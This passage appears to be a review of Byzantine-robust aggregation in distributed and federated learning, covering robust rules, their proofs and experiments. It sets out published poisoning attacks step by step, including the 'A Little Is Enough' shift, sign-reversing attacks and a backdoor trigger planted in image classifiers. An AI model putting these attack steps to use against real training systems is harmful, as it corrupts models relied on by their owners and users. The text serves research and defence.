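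This is mixed evidence for robust aggregation against bad data, especially compared with the SLSGD experiments, where plain averaging collapsed. The difference may be due to the attacks. A negative image still has the correct label, and a large enough network can probably learn to recognise both versions, whereas a false label contradicts the honest clients' data. The case for replacing the average is much clearer when attackers send deliberately extreme models.

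A geometric median can take either gradients or models as its input. Pillutla and colleagues describe aggregating models as "irreconcilably different" from aggregating gradients, which seems to contradict the idea that the rules carry over, but their evidence is plots in which the two kinds of vector form differently shaped clouds. This difference in how the honest vectors spread affects how large an error the inequality permits and how easily a false vector can go undetected.

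### From individual rules to a general method

In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues write that federated learning and data-centre training share the same weak point, the updates that remote workers send to the shared model. They list the median, Krum and the trimmed mean as common replacements for the average and cite proofs that such rules can work in federated settings. They also warn that these proofs may rely on assumptions that real learning problems often violate, and that several robust rules had done little against attacks in federated experiments.

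Most of the theory still did not cover federated learning as it was practised. Allouah and colleagues wrote in their 2024 paper on FedRo that in most earlier work on Byzantine clients, the server queried every client in every round and each client took only one local step. They knew of only one earlier analysis that covered both client sampling and several local steps, by Data and Diggavi in 2021, and it applied to one special rule. When the number of parameters d exceeds the number of clients n, the computation for that rule grows as n³d, so with 100 clients it takes on the order of a hundred times as much computation as Krum.

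Allouah and colleagues proved that FedRo converges with any rule that satisfies the κ inequality, provided the server selects enough clients and the learning rates are suitable. They concluded that local steps and client sampling do not require special aggregation rules. This result, which came seven years after the first of the 2017 and 2018 rules, directly confirms that those rules could be reused.

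### Defences that assign the data

DRACO removes the attackers' influence completely, which is a much stronger guarantee than any robust rule gives, but it could not be moved to federated learning. Chen, Wang and colleagues emphasise that any convergence proof for training without attackers still applies to DRACO, whatever the loss. They also designed a second version in which the workers' sets of examples overlap in a cycle. Each worker sends a single combination of its gradients, and the server decodes these combinations with a Fourier method.

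In DRACO, the honest majority in each group sends identical vectors. Their spread is zero, so by the κ inequality any rule with a finite κ would return their vector exactly, and a majority vote is an easy way to do it. DRACO's advantage therefore comes from controlling what the honest workers compute, which a federated server cannot do.

DETOX, a successor to DRACO, uses less redundancy. Small groups of workers process the same examples, a majority vote within each group removes many false vectors, and the server then applies a robust rule to the vectors that win the votes. The robust rule would work with phones, but the voting would not. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) notes that methods of this family generally assume all workers have the same dataset.

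The survey also describes a scheme by Gupta and Vaidya that needs less computation, in which the server checks for faults only in randomly chosen rounds and averages normally in the others. If a check triples a round's computation and the server checks 5% of rounds, total computation rises by only 10%. The scheme works best when the same workers are faulty throughout, because the server can remove them once it catches them. This scheme, too, is less effective in federated learning among phones, because a faulty phone will probably take part only once and has usually done its damage by the time the server identifies it.

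Shuffling the examples among the workers is a milder way to control the data. It reduces the spread without eliminating it, which makes the ordinary robust rules much more accurate. A federated server cannot shuffle the examples, so its rule has to work with whatever spread the workers' data produces.

### Defences that need trusted data

A server that sees only the clients' vectors needs an honest majority. If it receives three zeros and three ones, it cannot tell which half came from honest clients. A server with some reliable examples of its own can do without an honest majority, because it can check which vectors are useful.

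Zeno, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta published in 2019 for distributed SGD, has the server score each gradient. The server estimates how much a step along the gradient would lower the loss on a small sample of its own, then subtracts a penalty for long vectors. It averages the gradients with the highest scores. FLTrust, from 2021, was designed for federated learning. Its server trains on a small trusted dataset in every round and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to its own. It also rescales the clients' updates to the length of its own update, so that an attacker cannot gain influence by sending a longer one.

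Neither method requires moving the clients' data, so both fit federated learning better than DRACO does. However, both need a trusted sample, and in the setting that Pillutla and colleagues describe, the server holds no data. Allouah and colleagues rejected a related technique in 2023 for the same reason. That technique was designed for training without a central server, and each honest machine compares incoming vectors with its own. A central server has no vector that it knows to be honest.

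A company could collect or write a small dataset for the purpose, and FLTrust assumes that it will. This may be easy for recognising handwritten digits, but for private messages or medical records the company would need examples of the kind of data that federated learning is supposed to leave with its owners. The dataset also has to resemble the clients' data. If it contains only one dialect, honest speakers of another may receive low scores because their updates point in a different direction.

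Some backdoor defences have the same problem. One approach prunes parts of a network that stay inactive on clean data, on the theory that a backdoor may use them. Kairouz and colleagues note that pruning requires clean examples representative of all the clients, and that methods that search for poisoned examples need access to the clients' data or similar data.

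## Attacks hidden in gradient noise, and momentum as the answer, 2019 to 2022

A robust rule has the same weaknesses whether the server applies it to gradients or to model changes. Its guarantee allows an error that grows with the spread of the honest vectors. In 2019 two groups showed how much damage an attacker can do within that error bound, even in distributed SGD with IID data, where honest vectors differ only by chance.

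### Staying within the honest spread

Attackers in earlier tests had mostly sent vectors far from the honest ones. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, had them shift every parameter slightly, in every round. The attack has three steps:

1. The Byzantine workers first train honestly. For each parameter, the attacker computes the mean of their values and the standard deviation u.
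2. The attacker chooses a number z, small enough that some honest workers will probably lie even further from the mean.
3. Every Byzantine worker sends the mean plus zu in every coordinate.

The attacker does not need to see the honest workers' vectors when all the data come from one distribution, because its own workers are then a representative sample of all workers. The workers in this design return trained parameters instead of gradients, so the attack also applies to FedAvg.

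Suppose 24 of 50 workers are Byzantine. If two honest values lie beyond the false one, those two and the 24 false values form a majority of 26, and the median is the false value. Baruch and colleagues therefore look for the point that 2 in 50 normally distributed values exceed, which is z = 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. This is slightly too large, because only 26 values are honest and on average only one of them would exceed it. Using 2 in 26 instead gives z = 1.43.

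The same vector also defeats Krum, which selects the vector with the lowest score. With independent noise in d coordinates, the squared distance between two honest vectors is about 2du². A false vector with z = 1 is at a squared distance of du² from the honest mean, so its squared distance from each honest vector is also about 2du². With 51 workers and f = 10, a Krum score is the sum of 39 squared distances. An honest vector scores about 78du², while a false one scores only about 60du² because it has nine identical copies at distance zero.

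Bulyan was designed to stop attackers who put a deviation of u√d into a single coordinate. An attack hidden in gradient noise spreads the same total deviation evenly across all coordinates, so none looks unusual. Bulyan's first step can help this attacker by raising the share of false vectors. With 51 workers and f = 12, it keeps 27 vectors, and if all 12 false ones are among them, their share rises from 24% to 44%.

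Baruch and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 51 workers, of which about a fifth were Byzantine and used z = 1. They reported these losses, which must be relative to the 59.6% accuracy without an attack, since one of them exceeds 59.6:

| Rule | Relative loss of accuracy | Resulting accuracy, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean (the variant used in Bulyan) | 45% | 33% |
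| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The undefended average did best because it dilutes the false vectors. If a fifth of the workers shift their vectors by u, the average moves by only 0.2u, whereas Krum's output can shift by the full u. Even with 5% of the workers Byzantine, Krum lost a third of its accuracy. But a server cannot go back to averaging, since the attacker could have one worker send an enormous vector.

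An attacker can also plant a backdoor within the same limits. In one experiment, the attacker trained a model to classify any image with a bright square in the corner as a 0, then limited every parameter to within 0.2u of the mean. With 24% of the workers Byzantine, the backdoor worked on at least 99.9% of marked MNIST images under all three robust rules, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than one point, from 96.1%. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 81% to 95% of marked images, but ordinary accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points, which a server might detect.

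In the conference version of *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch and colleagues stress that honest gradients must vary enough to hide the attack, and report that they do even on MNIST. The NeurIPS meta-review asked for a clearer threat model, because some of the aggregation rules might still be robust in the setting they were designed for. The proofs support that point, since they hold only under certain conditions. Krum's, for instance, requires the noise to be small relative to the gradient. But the paper's experiments show that ordinary training does not always meet such conditions.

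### Reversing the direction of the step

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) attacked the direction of the server's vector, F. A small step along −F lowers the loss only if the inner product F · ∇f(w) is positive. A bound on the distance between F and the true gradient does not guarantee a positive inner product when the gradient is shorter than that bound. This can happen near a minimum, where the gradient shrinks towards zero but the noise remains.

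Their example has three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1. Two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median of the sorted list −4, −2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 is −0.1. This lies within the honest range, as the median guarantees, but it has the wrong sign, so the server raises the parameter when it should lower it.

With 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the attacker can always make the median equal to the smallest of the 13 honest values. If the noise is normally distributed, that value is on average 1.67 standard deviations below the true gradient. For any parameter whose gradient is positive but smaller than 1.67 standard deviations, the average step goes in the wrong direction.

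An attacker can use large false values against the median but needs small ones against Krum. In another example from Xie and colleagues, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three Byzantine workers all send −0.1. The four nearest neighbours of each −0.1 are the other two copies and the honest values 0 and 0.02, which give it a score of 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, for 0, so Krum selects −0.1, although the honest mean is about 0.22.

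They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, starting the attack after training had made some progress. The Byzantine workers sent the honest mean multiplied by −ε. Against the median, 12 Byzantine workers made training fail at every positive ε tested, and training stalled even when they sent zeros. Against Krum, 11 Byzantine workers succeeded with ε = 0.1 and ε = 1 but failed with ε = 10.

This helps explain why the original experiments had looked reassuring. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against a reversed gradient scaled to a large length, which is the version Krum resists. Yin and colleagues had used false labels, which probably produce false gradients on both sides of the honest ones that partly cancel. The new tests were also severe because they used the largest number of attackers each rule can tolerate, far more than the attack in *A Little Is Enough* needed.

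### Small biases that add up

Neither attack needs to change the update much in a single round, because an attacker can push in the same direction every time, while honest noise varies in direction and largely cancels over many rounds. Suppose the loss is aw²/2 and the attacker adds a bias of −b to each gradient. Training then settles where the true gradient aw equals b, at w = b/a instead of 0, so the same bias moves the model further when the loss is flatter.

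Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that no rule can prevent this if it looks at each round separately. Their proof constructs two situations that such a rule cannot tell apart. With 100 workers, one parameter and f = 24, they could look like this:

- All the workers are honest, and the loss is w²/2 − 0.2w, with its minimum at 0.2. In each round, every worker has a 4% chance of drawing an unusual minibatch whose gradient is w − 5. Otherwise its gradient is w. The average is w − 0.2, as it should be.
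- The loss is w²/2, with its minimum at 0, and every honest worker sends exactly w. The attacker controls 24 workers. In each round it draws at random how many unusual minibatches there would have been in the all-honest case, and has that many of its workers send w − 5.

The number of unusual values averages four and almost never exceeds 24. The server therefore receives the same mixture of values in both situations, and any model it produces is wrong by at least 0.1 in one of them, no matter how many rounds it runs.

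Telling the two cases apart requires a record of which worker sent each value. If all workers are honest, each one eventually sends w − 5, but if there is an attacker, the same 24 workers send all the unusual values.

For strongly convex losses with curvature a, the theorem says that the excess loss remains at least of the order of

(f/n) · σ²/a,

where σ² is again the variance of an honest gradient. It applies to Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and both kinds of median. This does not contradict older convergence proofs such as Krum's, which promise only that training reaches a region whose size depends on the noise.

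The record is useful only if the same workers stay Byzantine. If the attacker can control different workers in each round, as Chen, Su and Xu allowed in 2017, the limit applies to every algorithm, with or without memory.

### Worker momentum and centered clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a remedy in which each worker keeps a running average of its own gradients, known as momentum. Write hᵢ for worker i's average, starting at zero, and v for the server's previous estimate of the gradient. One round goes as follows:

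1. The server sends w to all the workers.
2. Worker i computes a gradient gᵢ on a fresh minibatch.
3. It updates its average, hᵢ ← βhᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ, and sends hᵢ to the server. The constant β is typically 0.9 or 0.99.
4. The server measures how far each hᵢ lies from v. If the distance exceeds a limit τ, it shortens the difference hᵢ − v to length τ without changing its direction.
5. It adds the average of these differences to v and takes the step w ← w − ηv.

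Steps 4 and 5 contain the aggregation rule, centered clipping. A Byzantine worker can move v by at most τ/n, however long its vector is. In the earlier seven-value example, suppose the previous estimate is 1.0 and τ = 0.5. The honest values 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 differ from it by −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. Each −10 differs from it by −11, which the server shortens to −0.5. The seven differences now add up to −0.9, so the new estimate is 1.0 − 0.9/7 = 0.87, compared with an honest mean of 1.02.

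Clipping also avoids a fault that several older rules have even when nobody attacks. If honest gradients are +1 or −1 with equal probability, their expected value is 0, but the median of an odd number of them is always +1 or −1. Karimireddy and colleagues made a version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the one before, and trained on it with minibatches of one image. The median, the geometric median and Krum reached at most about 75% accuracy, which is the share of the two most common digits. The trimmed mean and centered clipping were not limited in this way.

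The theory for centered clipping covers only up to 10% Byzantine workers, and its error bound contains a constant of 4,000, which Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to reduce. The server also has to choose the clipping radius τ, which should reflect the spread of the honest vectors, although accuracy in their tests changed little over a wide range of values.

### Why momentum leaves less room to hide

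The running average gives the newest gradient a weight of 1 − β, the one before it (1 − β)β, and so on. If the noise is independent from round to round, the noise in the average has variance σ² times the sum of the squared weights. After many rounds this sum approaches (1 − β)/(1 + β).

| β | Variance of the noise | Typical size of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ² | σ |
| 0.9 | σ²/19 | 0.23σ |
| 0.99 | σ²/199 | 0.07σ |

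With momentum at β = 0.99, honest vectors lie about 14 times closer together. A shift of one standard deviation in each parameter, which used to hide an attacker, now puts it about 14 of the new, smaller standard deviations away, where a robust rule can limit its influence. To stay hidden, the attacker has to make the shift about 14 times smaller. Averaging its own vectors does not help the attacker, because averaging reduces noise but leaves a constant bias unchanged.

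Each worker must average its gradients over time before the server combines the workers' vectors. If the server averages its own outputs over time instead, the robust rule still receives the noisy gradients, so its outputs carry the bias, and averaging them does not remove it.

Larger minibatches would also reduce the noise, but a 199-fold reduction would require 199 times as many examples per round. Momentum achieves the same reduction by reusing old gradients, but workers computed those gradients at earlier values of w. A larger β brings the honest workers' averages closer together but can leave them further from the current gradient, so the learning rate must fall as β rises.

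With suitable settings, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that after T rounds the average squared length of the gradient is at most of the order of

√(σ²/T · (1/n + f/n)).

This bound falls to zero as training continues, so the permanent error disappears, but attackers still slow training down. With 100 workers and f = 10, the sum in brackets is 0.11, compared with 0.01 when f = 0, so reaching the same bound takes eleven times as many rounds.

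### The experiments and a general theorem

Karimireddy and colleagues tested five rules against four attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, repeating each run at least twice. The main text gives the number of Byzantine workers as 5 for most attacks, but the appendix gives it as 11. The value of z listed for *A Little Is Enough*, about 1.06, is consistent with 11.

In slides about the work, Karimireddy and colleagues report that without momentum this attack reduced every rule's accuracy by 20% to 60%. With momentum at β = 0.99, centered clipping matched the accuracy of training without attackers. Momentum generally helped the other rules too. In a separate test on MNIST, they combined clipping with up to 32 local steps, and more local steps improved accuracy. That is encouraging for federated learning, but the test included no attackers.

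El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault had independently observed in experiments that worker momentum helps against both attacks, but they had no convergence theory for it. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues gave a general convergence theory in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022). They call a rule resilient if, for any n − f inputs, the distance from its output to their mean is at most λ times the largest distance between two of them, where λ does not depend on the values of the inputs. This condition is a forerunner of the κ inequality, which uses the variance instead of the largest distance.

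Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that worker momentum makes training converge with any resilient rule, as long as fewer than half the workers are Byzantine. The honest workers' momentum averages draw closer together as training proceeds, so the error the rule is allowed to make shrinks too. The proof assumes only unbiased gradients with bounded variance and a loss whose gradient does not change abruptly. It covers the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and a variant of Krum, so these rules could stay as they were, provided the workers sent less noisy vectors.

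The rules still differ in the convergence speed they guarantee, which is higher when λ is smaller. No rule can have a λ below f/(n − f), which is 0.25 for 25 workers with f = 5. Averaging the most compact group of n − f vectors comes closest, with a λ of 0.5, while the Krum variant has about 2.2. But finding the most compact group means comparing 53,130 groups in every round, and almost 4.5 million with f = 11.

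Their 7,560 runs covered three image datasets, four attacks and six values of β. On MNIST with 5 of 15 workers Byzantine, and on CIFAR-10 with 5 of 25, resilient rules with β = 0.99 were about as accurate as averaging without attackers. The same rules without momentum could fail badly, especially against *A Little Is Enough*. A rule that does not meet the definition of resilience did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with and without momentum, so momentum alone was not enough.

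Centered clipping performed worse here than in the 2021 experiments. With β = 0.99, it withstood the *A Little Is Enough* attack but did very badly when attackers trained on false labels. It could do well at other settings, such as β = 0.9. Farhadkhani and colleagues could not show that it meets their definition, and objected that choosing τ requires knowing how noisy the gradients are. The evidence for worker momentum is therefore stronger than the evidence that clipping is the best rule to combine with it.

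### What the remedy asks of participants

Worker momentum requires each participant to store a vector as large as the model between rounds and to contribute to every round. Participants also need fixed identities, so that an attacker cannot discard a suspicious history and return under a new name. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance.

A few hospitals or banks can do all of this, since the server knows each one and they are almost always available.

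Phones usually cannot take part in enough rounds for momentum to average out the noise in their gradients. *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional SGD with Local Iterations on Heterogeneous Data* (Data and Diggavi, 2021) gives the example of next-word prediction on tens of millions of devices. If ten million phones are available and the server selects 500 in each of 1,000 rounds, at most one phone in twenty ever takes part, and very few do so twice. The first time a phone takes part, its running average is (1 − β)gᵢ, a single gradient multiplied by a constant. The noise is as large relative to the gradient as it would be without momentum, so an attacker can hide in it just as easily.

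The server could store the averages itself, but it would have to recognise returning phones, and most would never return. An attacker with many phones can also use different ones in each round, and in that case Karimireddy and colleagues' limit applies to every algorithm. The server can still reduce the noise within a round, for instance by having each phone use more of its examples.

Even for organisations, momentum averages out only the noise in their gradients. If two hospitals treat different kinds of patients, their running averages settle on different gradients, and an attacker can hide within that difference however long the hospitals average.

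## Clients with different data, client sampling and local steps, 2019 to 2026

Differences between clients' data can make a robust rule fail even when no client attacks. Suppose five honest clients send 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. Their mean is 1, but the median, the trimmed mean with f = 1 and Krum all give 0. If the fifth client is the only children's hospital in the group, these rules discard the information its update carries about children in every round.

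Larger minibatches make no difference here, because the fifth client would send 5 even if it used all its data. They would help if the 5 came from noise.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured how differences between workers' data affect accuracy on MNIST, using 20 honest workers and making each digit rarer than the one before it. Plain averaging reached about 98.8% accuracy whether they divided the images randomly or by digit. When they divided the images by digit instead of randomly, the accuracy of the coordinate-wise median fell from 97.7% to 80.4%, and that of the geometric median from 98.6% to 82.6%. The models trained with these medians had learned only the two or three most common digits.

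Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, found worse failures on CIFAR-10. They divided the images among 20 clients so unevenly that each client lacked some of the ten classes altogether. These are the accuracies without an attacker, where guessing would score 10%:

| Rule | FedSGD | FedAvg, 50 local steps |
|---|---|---|
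| Plain average | 81.2% | 63.4% |
| Centered clipping | 53.4% | 63.4% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 10.0% | 57.6% |
| Geometric median | 17.1% | 28.0% |
| Krum | 10.0% | 27.1% |

In the runs without attackers, the trimmed mean did about as well as plain averaging. On MNIST the two accuracies agree to the second decimal place, which suggests that the server trimmed nothing in these runs. The operator of a real server would not know that it was safe to turn trimming off.

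### Attacks that exploit the differences

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, designed attacks against particular aggregation rules. In each round, the attacker works out whether each parameter would rise or fall without an attack, and pushes it the other way. Against the median and the trimmed mean, the compromised clients send values just beyond the most extreme honest ones.

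Suppose 20 of 100 clients send values above all the honest ones. A server that uses the trimmed mean with f = 20 drops the 20 false values but also the 20 lowest honest ones, so the average of the remaining 60 is too high. If the honest values are normally distributed, the trimmed mean is too high by 0.42 standard deviations and the median by 0.32. The same attack therefore moves the model further when the honest clients differ more.

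An attacker who sees only the compromised clients can estimate the direction and the spread from their honest updates. With 100 clients, such an attacker guessed the direction correctly for 76% of a network's parameters. Fang and colleagues tested this version with 20 compromised clients and moderately uneven data, in which about half the images of each class went to one group of clients. The table gives the resulting error rates on MNIST and on images of tissue from cancer patients:

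| Rule | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack | Tissue, no attack | Tissue, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 75% | 29% | 73% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 6% | 28% | 17% | 57% |

When Fang and colleagues made the clients' data more uneven, the errors of the median and the trimmed mean rose, with and without the attack. Krum's error under attack was high throughout and fluctuated rather than rising steadily. These results are consistent with the published error bounds, which omit constant factors that matter a great deal in practice.

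Byzantine clients can also do damage by all copying the same honest client's update, as in the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced. Suppose three honest clients send 1 and two send 0, so the mean is 0.6 and the median is 1. If two attackers copy a client that sent 0, the median becomes 0. The server cannot reject the copied value as implausible, because an honest client also sent it. The attackers can add a little noise to their copies, since exact duplicates might arouse suspicion.

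In the 2023 experiments, five of the 20 clients were Byzantine. In one of the harshest attacks, they sent the average of the honest clients' updates, reversed and greatly enlarged. The best defence was a new rule from Li and colleagues, in which the server shortens long updates, sorts the updates into two groups by direction and averages the larger group. With FedAvg on CIFAR-10, accuracy under this rule was 78.4% when the images were divided randomly among the clients and 31.2% when they were divided unevenly. Every other rule did worse on the unevenly divided images.

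### Mixing the updates first

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a remedy called bucketing. The server shuffles the n vectors, divides them into buckets of s, averages each bucket, and then applies the robust rule to these averages.

Suppose six honest clients send 0 and four send 5. The mean is 2 and the median is 0. With buckets of two, the server averages the clients' values in pairs and takes the median of the five averages. In 900 of the 945 possible pairings, some 0s are paired with 5s and this median is 2.5. In the other 45 it is 0.

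Averaging vectors in buckets of s divides the expected squared distance between honest vectors by s, but a single attacker can spoil a whole bucket. If 4 of 20 clients are Byzantine, buckets of two leave up to 4 spoiled averages out of 10, and buckets of three can leave 4 out of 7, a majority. The server can use large buckets safely only when it expects few attackers. With suitable buckets, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the squared error of Krum and both kinds of median shrinks in proportion to the Byzantine fraction f/n.

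Their experiments used buckets of two. The first two columns of results repeat the MNIST test without attackers, and the last two show a balanced version in which 5 of 25 workers carried out the mimic attack:

| Rule | No attack | No attack, bucketing | Mimic | Mimic, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
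| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Bucketing helped the weaker rules considerably, though Krum still did poorly under the mimic attack. Plain averaging did best against that attack because a few extra copies of an honest update barely change the mean. Buckets of two do not help the lone client in the first example, because the median of the bucket averages is 0 no matter how the server groups 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5.

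The result of bucketing also depends on the shuffle. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah et al., 2023) removes this randomness with nearest-neighbour mixing. The server replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors nearest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. If six clients send 0, four send 5 and f = 1, the server replaces each value with an average of nine values. Each 0 becomes 15/9, or 1.67, and each 5 becomes 20/9, or 2.22. The median is then always 1.67, fairly close to the mean of 2.

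False vectors can enter these averages only by displacing honest vectors that are at least as far away, so distant false vectors are unlikely to be included. Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing makes κ, the error coefficient of a robust rule, shrink in proportion to f/n. Without mixing, κ already fell towards zero for the trimmed mean, but not for Krum or either median.

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that buckets of two can lower the share of attackers a rule withstands from a half to a quarter. Nearest-neighbour mixing is guaranteed to help only if the share of attackers, f/n, is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is less than one-ninth for any κ. It may still help when there are more attackers, but the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

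Wang and colleagues also explained that centered clipping, which performs well in the table, can fail because a clipped vector still pulls on the estimate. In the earlier example with seven values and a clipping limit of 0.5, if the server keeps repeating the clipping step, the estimate settles at 0.80 instead of the honest mean of 1.02. This bias grows with the differences between honest clients and with the number of attackers.

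Wang and colleagues propose a rule in which the server ignores any vector beyond the limit. Starting from an estimate of 1.0, this rule reaches 1.02. In most of their tests on three image datasets, it did better than its competitors. But it also ignores an honest client whose vector lies beyond the limit, whereas clipping leaves that client some influence. For example, with the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, a limit of 1 and a starting estimate of 0, clipping settles at 0.25 and the new rule stays at 0.

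### An error that no rule can remove

Suppose f of the n clients report a value c and all the others report 0. There are two possible explanations:

- Every client is honest, and f of them have unusual data. The correct answer is the mean, cf/n.
- The f clients are lying. The correct answer is the mean of the others, 0.

The server receives the same values in both cases, so it gives the same answer. The correct answers are cf/n apart, so the server's answer is wrong by at least cf/(2n) in one of the cases. With n = 100 clients, f = 10 and c = 5, the correct answers are 0.5 and 0. The safest choice is 0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 in both cases.

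A record of earlier rounds is no help, because an honest minority and a group of liars can both report c every time.

The usual measure of heterogeneity is ζ², an upper limit on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean. When all the clients in the example are honest, this average is c²(f/n)(1 − f/n), so the unavoidable squared error, c²f²/(4n²), is at least a quarter of (f/n)ζ². Karimireddy and colleagues proved more generally that, for any server algorithm, there are losses for which the squared gradient at the final model remains of the order of (f/n)ζ², however long training runs.

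Robust rules combined with bucketing or nearest-neighbour mixing reach an error of this order, so a better rule could improve little on them. The error can occur even when nobody attacks, because the limit depends on how many attackers the server has to allow for. If all five clients in the first example were known to be honest, the server could average their values and get 1.

Training can still reach the true minimum if all the honest gradients are zero at the same w, which may happen when a network is large enough to fit every client's data at once. Near that point the honest gradients are all close to zero, so an attacker can't pass off a large gradient as a normal difference between clients. Pathak and Wainwright had remarked that clients with a common minimum have little reason to train together, but this is less true of large networks, because a client that fitted its own data alone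 would get a model that does badly on examples only the others have.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved convergence in this case under a strict condition. The typical distance between a client's gradient and the honest mean must be at most B times the length of that mean, where B² < 1/(60c′ · f/n) and c′ is a constant that depends on the rule. Even with c′ = 1, if 10% of the clients are Byzantine, B must be below about 0.41.

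Another approach is to give each client a partly different model. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) lets each client fit its own final layer, the head, to its own data. The server applies a robust rule only to updates of the shared earlier layers, which turn raw inputs into useful features. In the example with 0 and c, a client with unusual data can store the difference in its head, so the server doesn't have to decide from that difference whether the client is lying.

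Toso and colleagues proved that this removes the permanent heterogeneity error. The remaining error comes from the limited data at each client and shrinks as clients collect more examples. The proof assumes that one set of shared features suits every honest client and that each client fits its head exactly. The clients also use momentum, so the method suits organisations better than phones that take part once.

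### How many clients to draw

All these guarantees assume that Byzantine clients send a minority of the vectors the server receives. In cross-device training, the server samples a new set of clients every round, which can by chance contain a Byzantine majority. For this reason, Li and colleagues used all 20 clients in every round of their experiments.

Suppose 10% of a very large population is Byzantine and the server draws ten clients per round. The probability that at least five are Byzantine is about 0.16% in a single round, but the probability of at least one such draw over 1,000 rounds is about 80%. Attackers who control the output for one round can replace the whole model.

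In their 2024 paper on FedRo, the version of FedAvg with a robust rule, Allouah and colleagues worked out how large the sample must be. Let n′ be the number of clients drawn and a the share of Byzantine clients that the rule can tolerate in a round. The share in the whole population, f/n, must be smaller than a. Define

D = a · ln(a/(f/n)) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − f/n)).

D is larger when the tolerated share is further above the true one. The probability that one draw exceeds the tolerated share is at most e^(−n′D), so the probability that any of T draws does so is at most T · e^(−n′D). To keep this below 1 − p, where p is the desired confidence, the server needs

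n′ ≥ ln(T/(1 − p)) / D,

or simply all n clients if the formula asks for more than that.

With 10% Byzantine clients, a tolerance of 30%, 1,000 rounds and 99% confidence, the logarithm is 11.5 and D is 0.154, so the server should draw about 75 clients. The table gives other cases for the same number of rounds and the same confidence, along with the trimmed mean's κ at each tolerance:

| Byzantine share overall | Tolerated share per round | Clients to draw | κ of the trimmed mean |
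|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 260 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 30% | 75 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 40% | 37 | 36 |
| 20% | 30% | 409 | 7.9 |
| 20% | 40% | 110 | 36 |

A higher tolerance allows smaller samples, but it also allows a larger error in each round.

The number of clients the server must draw each round does not grow with the population, so 75 are enough whether it draws from a thousand phones or ten million. The number grows only slowly with the length of training, to about 90 for 10,000 rounds. Production systems typically draw 50 to 5,000 phones per round, so many already draw enough. However, the formula assumes uniform draws from all clients, and an attacker whose phones are always charging and on wi-fi could make up a larger share of the available phones than of the population.

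*Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (Data and Diggavi, 2020) allowed for the worst possible draw, in which every Byzantine client is sampled, by requiring the total number of Byzantine clients to be below a quarter of the sample size. If 500 phones are drawn from ten million, at most 124 phones in the whole population can be Byzantine. The newer condition permits a million, but with a 1% risk of failure.

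Allouah and colleagues also found that beyond a certain sample size, drawing more clients no longer improves the order of the error that attackers cause. In the example with 10% Byzantine clients, that size is about 390. In an experiment on handwritten characters with 150 clients, 30 of them Byzantine, training failed when the server drew fewer than 30 clients per round. Allouah and colleagues proved that any algorithm that draws clients uniformly, not just FedRo, is too likely to draw an excessive share of attackers if its sample is smaller than the required size by more than a constant factor.

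### Several local steps

Local steps let the clients' models move apart, an effect known as client drift. The drift is worse when the clients have different data but, as Data and Diggavi note, it happens even when all the clients have identical data, because their minibatches differ.

For K local steps and gradient noise of variance σ², the error bound has a term proportional to Kζ², where ζ² measures heterogeneity between clients, and a noise term that also grows with K. This suggests that attackers can do more damage when clients take more local steps. The heterogeneity term remains even when every client is honest.

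The 2024 analysis of FedRo reached the opposite conclusion about noise. With a rule such as the trimmed mean, and a sample large enough to keep the share of attackers per round near f/n, the lasting squared error is of the order of

(f/n) · (σ²/K + ζ²).

If a client uses fresh examples at each step, the noise in the average of its K gradients has variance σ²/K. But the client's data shift its gradients in much the same direction at every step, so averaging leaves ζ² unchanged. If σ² = 10 and ζ² = 1, the sum in brackets is 11 for one step, 2 for ten steps and 1.1 for a hundred.

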